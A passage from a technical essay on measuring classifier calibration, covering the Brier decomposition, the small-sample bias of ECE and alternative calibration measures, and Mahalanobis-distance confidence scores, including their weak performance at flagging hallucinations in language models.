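This is lowest when c equals a_g, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Averaging over groups and rearranging the second term gives the Brier decomposition:

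Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ_g w_g (c_g − a_g)²
- resolution = Σ_g w_g (a_g − a)²
- uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Here w_g is the group's share of the predictions and a is the overall accuracy. Reliability is the squared version of what ECE measures, so lower is better, despite its name. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on a.

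For all three classifiers in the table, uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Resolution is 0 for the constant classifier and 0.0525 for the other two. Overconfidence adds only 0.008 to the Brier score, far less than the 0.0525 that separating the groups takes off. ECE covers the 0.008 and leaves out the 0.0525. (The decomposition is exact only when all predictions in a group share one confidence. With ordinary bins, small terms for the variation inside each bin remain.)

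### A benchmark with three different winners

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, compared methods for estimating the probability that a language model's final answer is correct. They used 347,496 answers from six open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They trained each method on questions from ten datasets and tested it on six others, covering mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning.

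The best method differed depending on whether it was chosen by AUROC, ECE or Brier score. ETTIN, a text encoder that reads the whole written-out reasoning, had the best AUROC, 0.672. ETTIN-HGA, the same encoder with an added layer that represents how the reasoning divides into steps, had the best ECE, 0.148. A graph network that works on the models' internal representations had the best Brier score, 0.208, but its ECE of 0.175 was seventh best of the ten methods in the main comparison.

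The main results of Khanmohammadi and colleagues are weak evidence for the persistent trade-off they describe between discrimination and calibration. ETTIN-HGA's AUROC of 0.670 was only 0.002 below the highest, while the standard deviation across reasoning models was 0.03 to 0.04. Some methods also did poorly on both measures. For example, asking the models to state their confidence in words gave an AUROC of 0.603 and an ECE of 0.279.

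In their preliminary experiments, tuning methods for AUROC alone often led to very poor calibration, so they switched to a weighted sum of AUROC and 1 − ECE. This is what one would expect if discrimination and calibration are separate properties and training improves only the one it targets. Post-hoc calibration could correct the probabilities, although a map fitted on ten datasets may not suit six others.

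None of the methods was very good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.67 means that a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about two times in three.

### How small test sets inflate ECE

ECE can also mislead in the other direction, because a perfectly calibrated classifier will almost never get an ECE of exactly 0 on a finite test set. Take a bin of n predictions, each with a probability p of being correct and a confidence of p. The number of correct predictions varies by chance, and the bin's accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). If n is reasonably large, the accuracy is roughly normally distributed around p. The average absolute deviation of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected gap is about

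√(2p(1 − p) / (πn)).

Chance differences between confidence and accuracy do not cancel between bins, because ECE averages their absolute values. With 1,500 test cases in 15 equal-size bins, each bin holds 100. If every case has a confidence of 0.8 and an 80% chance of being correct, the true calibration error is 0, but the expected ECE is about 0.032. With 15,000 cases it is about 0.010. Halving this expected ECE takes four times as many cases.

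The bias is largest for well-calibrated classifiers. Suppose each bin holds 100 examples and has a true gap of 0.02. The expected ECE is then about 0.036, barely above the 0.032 for a perfectly calibrated classifier. If the true gap is 0.10, the expected ECE is 0.100, because chance rarely reverses the sign of such a large gap. With a test set of 1,500, we can therefore detect poor calibration but can hardly distinguish good calibration from perfect calibration. Posocco and Bonnefoy found that every estimator they tried had very high errors on their smallest test sets, and they advise against evaluating calibration on so little data.

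*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar et al.) corrects the bias for squared gaps. In a bin of n predictions with true accuracy p, chance adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected squared gap. The correction estimates this amount from the bin's observed accuracy and subtracts it. For example, if a bin of 100 predictions has a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.84, the squared gap is 0.0016. The correction is 0.84 × 0.16 / 99, or about 0.0014, which leaves about 0.0002. A single bin's corrected value can be negative, so the correction makes sense only for the total across bins.

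Roelofs and colleagues (2022) instead reduce the bias by choosing the number of bins. They keep adding equal-size bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. When the data are noisy, this typically leaves fewer bins, with more cases in each.

ECE averages absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so sampling noise can make it positive even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. To estimate the size of this effect, one can keep the classifier's confidences, repeatedly simulate outcomes as though every confidence were exactly right, and compute the ECE each time. If the real ECE lies within the range of these simulated values, the test set provides no clear evidence of miscalibration. Subtracting the average simulated ECE from the real one would overcorrect if the classifier is badly calibrated, because noise then inflates its ECE much less.

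Bootstrap confidence intervals for the ECE can also mislead. The usual bootstrap repeatedly resamples the test set with replacement and recomputes the ECE each time, which adds a second round of chance variation to that already in the test set. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with 1,500 cases, the average bootstrap ECE would be about √2 × 0.032, or 0.045. An interval taken directly from those values would be too high and would almost never include 0.

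### When ECE rises but the probabilities improve

Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025), in *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, report a case in which ECE and the proper scoring rules disagree. Their network classifies virus particles used in gene therapy as empty, carrying single-stranded DNA or carrying double-stranded DNA. They recalibrated its probabilities with a linear map on the logarithms of probability ratios, which reduces to Platt scaling when there are two classes. On 310 test cases, log loss fell from 0.425 to 0.410 and the Brier score (computed over all three classes) fell from 0.243 to 0.233, but overall ECE rose from 0.016 to 0.022.

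Das and colleagues say that ECE rose because the set of predictions with high confidence changed. Average confidence in correct predictions rose from 0.872 to 0.885, while confidence in wrong ones stayed at about 0.716. Almost all of the increase in ECE came from the confidence bin between 0.5 and 0.6, where accuracy after recalibration was 46% and confidence was 55%. The largest improvement was for single-stranded DNA, the hardest class, whose log loss fell from 0.724 to 0.540.

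That explanation is plausible, but the rise in ECE is too small to need explaining. If 310 predictions fell evenly into five bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier with 83% accuracy would have an expected ECE of about 0.04. Both reported values are below that, and the rise of 0.006 is equivalent to about two of the 310 predictions. The improvements in log loss and Brier score are also uncertain because they come from the same 310 cases. Das and colleagues also fitted their map to the 1,241 examples in the network's training set instead of a separate calibration set, which could itself have made the probabilities too confident.

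The "geometric" part of the method concerns output probabilities, and representations play no role in it. A list of three probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty in each class. Das and colleagues measure the distance d from this point to the corner of the predicted class, using a formula from information geometry, and define a reliability score R:

d = 2 arccos(√p_max), R = exp(−d)

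Here p_max is the largest calibrated probability. R depends only on p_max and rises with it, so it ranks predictions exactly as p_max does. R's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.801, and Das and colleagues confirm that the maximum probability does about equally well. R also isn't a probability, since it is about 0.40 when p_max is 0.8.

Ranking still had a much larger practical effect than recalibration. Recalibration reduced the number of errors from 52 to 51. Passing the 107 cases with the lowest scores to a human caught 37 of those 51, and the error rate among the remaining 203 was 6.9%. The cutoff on R was 0.445, which corresponds to a calibrated probability of 0.845.

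### Measuring the distance from calibration

Even with unlimited data, tiny changes in confidence can greatly change the population ECE. Suppose half of a classifier's predictions are wrong and have a confidence of 0.499, while the other half are right and have a confidence of 0.501. Accuracy is 0 at the first value and 1 at the second, so the ECE is 0.499. Moving every confidence by 0.001, to 0.5, would reduce the ECE to 0.

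Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, use an example of this kind to motivate a different definition. The distance from calibration is the average amount by which one would have to change the confidences to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated set:

distance(f) = min over calibrated g of E[ |f(x) − g(x)| ]

In the example this is at most 0.001. Their theory covers two-class problems, but it applies to top-label confidence if the two classes are "correct" and "wrong".

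The definition is hard to use directly. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proved that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Estimating the distance from samples is also hard, because the number of samples needed grows at least with the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is enormous for photographs.

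Researchers therefore look for measures that are easy to estimate and that stay within known limits of the distance. Smooth calibration error is one of them. It assigns a weight w(v) between −1 and 1 to each confidence v and finds the weights that maximise

E[ w(v) × (outcome − v) ].

With no restriction on the weights, the error is largest when the weight is 1 wherever the classifier is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, and this largest value is the ECE. Smooth calibration error requires the weight to change by no more than the confidence does. The weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can then differ by at most 0.002, so the two halves of the example almost cancel and the error is about 0.0005. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can compute the smooth calibration error, and the number of samples needed for a precision of ε grows as 1/ε², regardless of the number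 of possible inputs.

For each pair of predictions, kernel calibration error multiplies the two values of (outcome − confidence) and weights the product by how similar the two confidences are. The error is the square root of the average over all pairs. Two errors at similar confidences increase it if they are in the same direction and reduce it if they are in opposite directions. Błasiok and colleagues show that if the weight is the Laplace kernel, exp(−|v − v′|), where v and v′ are the two confidences, a large distance from calibration always produces a substantial kernel error, but that this guarantee fails for the equally common Gaussian kernel.

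The guarantees are loose, however. Błasiok and colleagues prove that any measure using only confidences and outcomes can determine the true distance only up to roughly a square root. By their inequalities, a smooth calibration error of 0.01 guarantees only that the true distance is below about 0.57. This is a worst case, and typical classifiers are probably much closer to calibrated.

Adding the width of the widest bin to the binned ECE gives a tighter guarantee. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the distance from calibration never exceeds this sum. With 15 equal-width bins, a population binned ECE of 0.01 guarantees a distance of at most 0.077. The added width accounts for errors that may have cancelled inside a bin.

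None of these measures solves the problem of the constant classifier, because its distance from calibration, smooth calibration error and kernel calibration error are all 0.

### Bounds on the true error

The true ECE could be larger than the estimate, so a hospital or regulator may want a guarantee that the true ECE is below some limit. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) derive upper bounds that hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for any finite number of cases. Bounding the true ECE, like estimating it, is difficult because accuracy might change abruptly with confidence.

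Their first bound requires a limit on how much accuracy rises and falls in total as confidence goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, this total is at most 1. Assuming that accuracy never falls is often reasonable for a trained classifier, although data cannot confirm it.

The second bound needs no such assumption because the method changes the classifier by adding a small random perturbation to each confidence before anyone uses it. Accuracy at a given perturbed confidence is then an average over nearby original confidences, so it must change smoothly. Ciosek and colleagues estimate that smooth curve from part of the data, measure its average gap from the stated confidence on the rest, and add margins for estimation error. Perturbations of about 1/64 had almost no effect on AUROC in three tasks.

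These guarantees take a lot of data. The better method needed about 10 million cases to bring the bound within about 0.02 of the true error. In theory this gap shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so a test set of 50,000 would leave a gap of roughly 0.12, which is too wide to certify most of the classifiers for which people report ECE.

In the same experiments, ordinary binned ECE was highly competitive on three of four artificial datasets with known calibration error. On the fourth, its estimation error stayed large even as the amount of data grew. With real data, nobody knows in advance which of these cases applies.

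### Confident mistakes

ECE counts a gap of 0.05 the same at every confidence level. If a classifier states 0.55 and is right 50% of the time, its error rate is 50% instead of the expected 45%. If it states 0.95 and is right 90% of the time, its error rate is 10%, twice the expected 5%. Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) to capture this difference. CSR is the average score over all predictions, where a wrong prediction scores 1/(1 − confidence) and a correct one scores 0.

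CSR is the average over all predictions of a score that is 1/(1 − c) for a wrong prediction at confidence c and 0 for a correct one. A calibrated classifier is wrong with probability 1 − c at confidence c, so its expected score is 1 and its CSR should be close to 1. Higher values indicate overconfidence. If one of 1,000 predictions is wrong at a confidence of 0.9999, it adds 10 to the CSR but at most 0.001 to the ECE. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that, for any dataset of N predictions with at least one wrong, some choice of confidences makes the ECE less than 1/N and the CSR arbitrarily large.

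They also tested recalibration methods on 15 datasets with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 on two datasets before recalibration, on none after Platt scaling and on ten after isotonic regression. Isotonic regression fits a step function, which can assign a confidence of exactly 1 if the top group in the calibration set contains no errors. A single later mistake in that group then has an enormous effect on CSR. This matters for geometric scores because isotonic regression is a common way to turn them into probabilities.

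CSR can also mislead, because calibration errors can cancel as they do inside a bin. If half the predictions have a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.7, and the other half have 0.9 and 0.95, the two halves contribute 1.5 and 0.5, which average to a CSR of exactly 1. The ratio is also very noisy for confident classifiers. With 1,000 predictions at 0.999, its standard deviation under perfect calibration is about 1, so a value of 2 would not be unusual. Martin-Maroto and colleagues convert the deviation from 1 into a "risk probability", but this is one minus the p-value of a test, not the probability that the classifier is overconfident.

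### The case for keeping ECE

ECE is easier to interpret than its replacements. An ECE of 0.02 means confidence differs from accuracy by two percentage points on average. Ciosek and colleagues defend using the absolute difference for this reason, and they also connect it to decisions. If each wrong prediction costs $100 and someone uses the stated confidences to forecast the cost, a true calibration error of 0.02 means the forecast is off by $2 per prediction on average. Smooth and kernel calibration errors cannot be interpreted this directly.

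The sudden jumps in ECE may also be rare in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) smooths the logits to construct a version of ECE without jumps, and finds that it tracks ordinary ECE closely. The paper is mainly theoretical and calls for a large-scale check of published ECE results.

ECE is adequate for most comparisons if the test set has tens of thousands of cases and the researchers also report a proper scoring rule and AUROC. The proper score cannot replace ECE because it combines calibration and discrimination in one number. The constant classifier has a Brier score of 0.16 despite perfect calibration, and a classifier that discriminates better could get the same score with badly miscalibrated confidence.

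The constant classifier also sets a minimum standard for any geometric score. At 80% accuracy, a confidence estimate needs a Brier score below 0.16 to be more informative than the base rate. To justify the extra work of extracting representations, it must also beat the maximum softmax probability after temperature scaling on the same test cases.

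## How does distance from class centres become a probability?

One popular geometric score is an input's distance from the average representation of each class. Mahalanobis distance suits this score because it measures the gap in each direction relative to the spread of the data in that direction. Straight-line distance ignores that spread, which makes it a poor choice because representations vary much more in some directions than in others. A gap of 3 is unremarkable in a direction where members of a class typically differ by 5, but extreme where they typically differ by 0.1.

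Most later work builds on the version from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They run the training examples through a trained classifier and record each representation z, usually from the layer just before the logits. For each class k they compute the mean representation μ_k. They then subtract from each representation the mean of its own class, pool all the differences, and compute a single covariance matrix S, which records how much the representations vary in each direction and how the directions are correlated. The squared Mahalanobis distance from z to the centre of class k is

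D_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_k).

If the directions are uncorrelated, this is the squared gap in each direction divided by the variance in that direction, added up over all directions.

The classes share one covariance matrix because a single class usually has too few examples to estimate its own, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. CIFAR-100, for example, has 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 examples of a 512-dimensional representation has no inverse, so D_k would be undefined.

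### From distances to class probabilities

Turning these distances into probabilities requires an assumption about how each class is distributed. Suppose the representations of class k follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, with mean μ_k and covariance S. The density of class k at z is then proportional to exp(−D_k/2), with the same constant for every class because they all share S. If class k makes up a share π_k of all inputs, Bayes' rule gives

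P(class k | z) = π_k exp(−D_k/2) / (π_1 exp(−D_1/2) + … + π_K exp(−D_K/2)).

This is a softmax with logits log π_k − D_k/2. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

D_k = zᵀS⁻¹z − 2μ_kᵀS⁻¹z + μ_kᵀS⁻¹μ_k.

The term zᵀS⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels. Each logit is then a linear function of z with weights μ_kᵀS⁻¹ and a constant term, as in the last layer of an ordinary classifier.

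Lee and colleagues suggest on this basis that the representations in an ordinary softmax classifier might also be Gaussian. The inference is weak, because other distributions can lead to a linear softmax too. They also tested the idea by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest centre, which matched the accuracy of the softmax on three image datasets. This result is good evidence that the centres are in sensible places, but weaker evidence for the Gaussian shape, which the probabilities also depend on.

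The probabilities can be miscalibrated even if the shape is right. A network has fitted its training examples, so they may lie closer to their class centres than new examples do, which would make S too small. If S is half its correct value, every D_k doubles. With equal class shares, the differences between logits also double, and a probability that should be 0.73 becomes 0.88. A temperature that is too low has the same effect, so temperature scaling can correct this error.

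### Two points with the same probability

Suppose a two-dimensional representation space has one class centred at (0, 0) and another at (4, 0). Both classes have a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, with no correlation, and they are equally common.

The squared distances from the point (1, 2) are

- 1²/4 + 2²/1 = 4.25 to the class at (0, 0);
- 3²/4 + 2²/1 = 6.25 to the class at (4, 0).

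Suppose two classes have centres at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and each class's logit is minus half the squared distance from the point to its centre. For the point (0.5, 0), the squared distances are 0.25 and 2.25. They differ by 2, so the logits differ by 1, and the class at (0, 0) gets a probability of σ(1), or 0.73. For the point (0.5, 20), the squared distances are 400.25 and 402.25. These also differ by 2, so the probability is again 0.73.

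The point (1, 20) is 20 standard deviations above both centres. If the Gaussian assumption holds, about 8% of inputs from the class at (0, 0) lie at least as far from that centre as (1, 2), but only about one in 10⁸⁷ lies at least as far out as (1, 20). The vertical gap doesn't affect the class probability, because it adds 400 to both squared distances and cancels.

The relative distance, which is the difference between the distances to the two centres, determines the predicted class and its probability. A large absolute distance indicates that the input is unlike anything in the training data. Lee and colleagues use only the absolute distance in their score, which is −D_k for the nearest class.

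### Familiar is not the same as correct

In one test, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, then tested it on CIFAR-10 images mixed with photographs of house numbers. AUROC here is the chance that a CIFAR-10 image scores higher than a house-number image. It was 89.9% for the maximum softmax probability and 93.9% for Mahalanobis distance. Slightly changing each image's pixels to raise its score and combining distances from several layers raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 99.1%. Without these two additions, Mahalanobis distance did worse than ODIN, a softmax-based detector that also alters the image, which reached 96.7%.

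Lee and colleagues call the additions "calibration techniques", but none of their detection metrics compares a stated probability with observed accuracy. They choose the layer weights by logistic regression, which gives the probability that an input is familiar, but a classifier can easily be wrong about familiar inputs. For example, the point (2, 0) lies midway between the two centres. Its squared distance to each is only 1, which is ordinary, but any prediction there has a 50% chance of being wrong.

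A confidence estimate can use both kinds of distance. One option is to fit

P(correct | z) = σ(a + bD + cm)

on a calibration set, where D is the squared distance to the nearest centre and m is the gap between the two largest logits. This should work for familiar inputs. For unfamiliar ones it depends on extrapolation, because an ordinary calibration set contains no squared distances anywhere near 400. If distance hardly matters among familiar inputs, b will be close to zero and the confidence at (1, 20) may stay high. If b is clearly negative, the confidence there will drop almost to zero. That is right for an input that belongs to neither class. But if the input is an odd-looking member of one of the two classes, even a random guess would be correct half the time.

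### Why the signal fades in many dimensions

Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, which makes absolute distance a noisier signal. Under the Gaussian assumption, a familiar input's squared distance from its own class centre averages d, the number of dimensions, with a standard deviation of √(2d). Suppose an unfamiliar input is five standard deviations off in one direction and ordinary in all the others. This adds 25 to its expected squared distance. The increase is easy to notice in 10 dimensions, where familiar inputs' squared distances have a standard deviation of 4.5, but hard to notice in 512 dimensions, where the standard deviation is 32.

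*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in a network trained on CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, which contains similar photographs of different objects. The two sets differed clearly in the 120 directions with the most variance. They looked alike in the remaining directions, but those directions made up a large part of the total distance. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 74.9%, worse than the 80.1% for the maximum softmax probability.

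Their solution, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance:

R_k(z) = D_k(z) − D_0(z).

D_0 is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, ignoring the class labels. In directions where the classes don't differ, D_k and D_0 are nearly equal, so they cancel when subtracted. The subtraction raised AUROC to 81.0% on the CIFAR test, only slightly above the softmax. On a genomics benchmark, it raised AUROC from 53.1% to 69.0%, compared with 66.5% for the softmax.

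The subtraction can also remove the evidence of novelty. In the two-class example, the background Gaussian has its mean at (2, 0), a horizontal variance of 8 and a vertical variance of 1. (The horizontal variance is larger than within a class because it includes the gap between the centres.)

| Point | Probability of predicted class | Squared distance to nearest centre | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
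| (0, 0) | 0.88 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 0.73 | 4.25 | 0.125 |
| (1, 20) | 0.73 | 400.25 | 0.125 |
| (−20, 0) | over 0.999 | 100 | 39.5 |

Relative distance cannot distinguish (1, 20) from (1, 2) because the classes do not differ vertically. But it identifies (−20, 0) as unusual, even though the class probability there is close to 1. It is therefore best suited to detecting inputs that are unusual in the directions that separate the known classes, and it could miss inputs that are unusual in other ways.

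The advantage of relative distance mostly disappeared when Ren and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained models on the classification task. Plain distance was slightly ahead in three of six comparisons, and only genomics showed a big difference (55.9% for plain distance against 72.0% for relative distance). They suggest this is because fine-tuning removes most of the directions that don't help separate the classes. Plain distance was also unstable on the genomics task, where it became less informative as one network trained from scratch became more accurate. The network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the AUROC of plain distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%.

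S is also hard to estimate. A covariance matrix for 512 dimensions has 131,328 distinct entries. With 50,000 Gaussian training examples, the squared distances of new inputs would be only about 1% too large on average, but with 1,000 examples they would be about twice as large as they should be. The errors would also vary by direction, because S⁻¹ exaggerates gaps in any direction where the estimate understates the variance. With fewer examples than dimensions, S has no inverse, and any distance depends on how the software works around that. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that relative Mahalanobis distance is also less effective in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate.

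### Normalising the representations

Mahalanobis distance also depends on the length of the representation, its straight-line distance from the origin. Müller and Hein show in *Mahalanobis++* (2025) that Mahalanobis distance and length can be strongly correlated, and that unfamiliar inputs with short representations may be mistaken for familiar ones. They divide each representation by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances. The representations (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only their direction affects the distance.

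Normalised representations better fit the assumption that classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, and they improved detection across the tasks and architectures in the study. The better fit should also improve the class probabilities, but the detection results do not establish that. Normalising also discards any information that a representation's length contained about errors. A hybrid method might recover some of it from the logits, which usually grow with that length.

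*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) extends this method by adding the variance of an input's squared distances to all the class centres. A familiar input tends to be close to one centre and about equally far from the others, which gives a high variance. For unfamiliar inputs, the nearest centre stands out less. Kim and Yoon's combined score had the best average detection results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet among the methods they compared.

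In the two-class example, however, the variance is 1 at both (1, 2) and (1, 20), because adding the same amount to every distance doesn't change the variance. The variance is therefore another measure of relative distance, and the score can detect a point like (1, 20) only by also using the nearest distance. The theory behind the score also assumes that all class centres are equally far apart, which is possible for K classes only in at least K − 1 dimensions. A Vision Transformer with 768-dimensional representations therefore cannot meet this assumption on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. As with Lee and colleagues, the evaluation covers detection but not calibration.

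### Feature collapse

All these scores assume that unfamiliar inputs have unusual representations, which feature collapse prevents. In the two-class example, the vertical coordinate does not affect the class probabilities, so a network could drop it without increasing its training loss. The points (1, 2) and (1, 20) would then both become the number 1, with a squared distance of 0.25 from the nearest centre.

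Three methods from around 2020 try to prevent this during training. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues proposed DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification. It replaces the softmax with a separate score for each class:

K_k(z) = exp(−‖W_k z − e_k‖² / (2nσ²)).

W_k is a learned matrix for class k, e_k is the class centre, n is the number of coordinates in e_k, and σ here is a chosen width. The score is 1 at the centre and approaches 0 far away. The scores of different classes don't have to add up to 1, so an input far from every centre gets a low score for all of them. DUQ discourages collapse by adding a penalty to the training loss when the scores respond too little or too much to small changes in the input.

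These scores need checking against observed accuracy before we can read them as probabilities. In the two-class example, the simpler formula exp(−D_k/2) correctly gives the point (1, 20) a score of practically zero. But it gives (1, 2) only 0.12, although the prediction there is correct 73% of the time. DUQ's training pushes its scores towards the right frequencies on familiar data, but far from that data, a score of 0.12 need not correspond to 12% accuracy.

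SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. It aims to keep distances in representation space within fixed multiples of distances between inputs:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖.

The lower limit prevents collapse. SNGP enforces both limits through spectral normalisation, which restricts how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. A residual layer outputs its input plus a correction, g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most c, where c < 1, the whole layer multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

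The guarantee has three weaknesses. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, the lower limit allows distances to shrink by a factor of about 1,000. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must also map some different inputs to the same point. Finally, the inequality concerns distances between pixel values, which can be small for photographs of different objects and large for photographs of the same object.

SNGP's other component is a Gaussian-process output layer, which gives each logit a mean m_k and a variance v that grows as the representation moves away from the training data. An approximate formula for the class probabilities is

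softmax(m_k / √(1 + πv/8)).

This is temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input. For example, v = 7.6 gives a temperature of 2, which would lower the cat photograph's confidence from 0.84 to 0.63. SNGP is one of the few methods here that build distance directly into the class probabilities, so we can use ECE to test the effect of distance. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues reported that SNGP had a lower ECE than an ordinary network of the same architecture, and that the improvement was larger on corrupted images.

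The third method is DDU, the deep deterministic uncertainty of Mukhoti and colleagues. It also uses spectral normalisation, but it keeps the ordinary softmax. After training, it fits a Gaussian to each class and computes the overall density at z:

q(z) = π_1 N(z; μ_1, S_1) + … + π_K N(z; μ_K, S_K).

N(z; μ_k, S_k) is the Gaussian density of class k, and each class here has its own covariance matrix S_k. A low density q indicates a novel input. DDU doesn't use q to compute the class probabilities, so its ECE is the ECE of its softmax, and a low ECE is no evidence that the density is calibrated.

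Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) compared methods of this kind in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. They made the test data gradually less like the training data and also extended the methods to image segmentation. The methods detected unfamiliar inputs well, but their calibration under these shifts was poor. Because many of the scores are not probabilities, Postels and colleagues measured how well uncertainty orders predictions by accuracy, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration as defined here. If that reading is right, the problem they found is more serious than miscalibration, since no increasing map from scores to probabilities can repair a bad ordering.

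### Distance and hallucination in language models

Language models are a harder test for distance-based methods because free text has no fixed classes and therefore no class centres. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tests 46 uncertainty estimators, including three based on distance. These three average the model's internal representations over the words of a response and measure the distance to a single centre, fitted on 1,000 training examples for the task. One of these, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a second centre, fitted on general web text. Another, robust density estimation, first reduces the number of dimensions and then uses a covariance estimate that is less sensitive to outliers.

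The study covers four tasks: staying faithful to supplied documents, answering short factual questions, writing long factual answers, and refusing questions about things that do not exist. Agnimo and colleagues chose Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B because the document task comes with human labels for these models' responses. The models are small and date from 2023, so the results may not hold for current ones.

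Plain and relative Mahalanobis distance were each among the five worst estimators in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and robust density estimation was among them in 7. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models, where 0.5 is chance and higher values mean that wrong responses more often get higher uncertainty than correct ones. The last row uses only the probability the model assigned to its own response.

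| Estimator | Documents | Short answers | Long answers | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Response probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The AUROC of 0.27 on the document task is well below chance, which means that wrong responses tended to lie closer to the centre than right ones. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated responses need not be unusual, because the same model produces all the responses. The base rates are consistent with this, since more than half of the responses were wrong in every combination of task and model, and over 80% were wrong on short answers and refusals. If the training responses were wrong about as often, the centre mostly represents wrong responses, and being close to it doesn't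 indicate that a response is right. An image classifier's class centres, by contrast, come from examples with known labels.

Response length may also contribute. Longer responses to the document task contained hallucinations more often, and averaging over more words probably brings a response closer to the centre, just as the mean of a large sample varies less than the mean of a small one.

A fitted map could use a reversed ordering by letting confidence rise with distance. But the slope would have to change with the task, because distance carried almost no information about short answers.

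The covariance estimate may also be partly responsible. The representations in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 dimensions, far too many for 1,000 examples to give a reliable estimate. One hybrid method in the study averages two percentile ranks, one for Mahalanobis distance and one for perplexity, which measures how improbable the response's words were under the model. Its AUROC matched that of perplexity alone to two decimal places on all four tasks. This would happen if nearly every test response lay farther from the centre than all the training responses did, because the distance rank would then almost always be 1 and add almost no information. Fitting a covariance matrix to too few examples tends to inflate the distances of new responses in this way. If this explanation is correct, the study underestimates how well distance could perform with more training data.

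Only one of the study's metrics, rank-calibration error (RCE), measures calibration. AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve measure discrimination, and the prediction–rejection ratio measures how much average quality improves when the most uncertain responses are dropped. RCE measures whether responses with higher uncertainty have lower average quality, using ten groups of equal size. It is 0 if average quality falls from each group to the next more uncertain one, and 0.5 if it rises each time. Mahalanobis distance had an RCE of 0.48 on the document task and between 0.32 and 0.45 on the others, compared with 0.13 to 0.19 for the response probability.

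RCE does not require the scores to be probabilities, and any increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged. A confidence of 80% could therefore correspond to an accuracy of 50% without affecting RCE. The study does not report ECE, so its evidence against distance concerns how well distance ranks responses.

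## What do nearest neighbours add to a classifier's confidence?

A class centre reduces all the training examples of a class to one point, which loses a lot of information if the examples form several clusters. If a network puts photographs of cats' faces in one region and photographs of whole cats in another, the centre may lie in the empty space between them. Nearest-neighbour methods keep the individual examples and compare a new input with the few closest to it in representation space.

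An input's nearest neighbours provide two kinds of evidence, their labels and their distances. Suppose a classifier predicts "cat" and nine of the input's ten nearest neighbours are cats. That supports the prediction if the neighbours are close. But every input has ten nearest neighbours, however far away, so a bicycle's could also be nine cats and a dog. If the neighbours are five cats and five dogs, all close, the input is familiar but ambiguous.

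### Counting the neighbours' votes

The simplest label-based score is the share of the k nearest neighbours that belong to the predicted class. If the classifier predicts "cat" and nine of the ten nearest neighbours are cats, the score is 0.9. This score is often badly calibrated when read as a probability.

One reason is that the neighbours usually come from the training set, whose examples form purer groups than new examples do, so their votes are unanimous too often.

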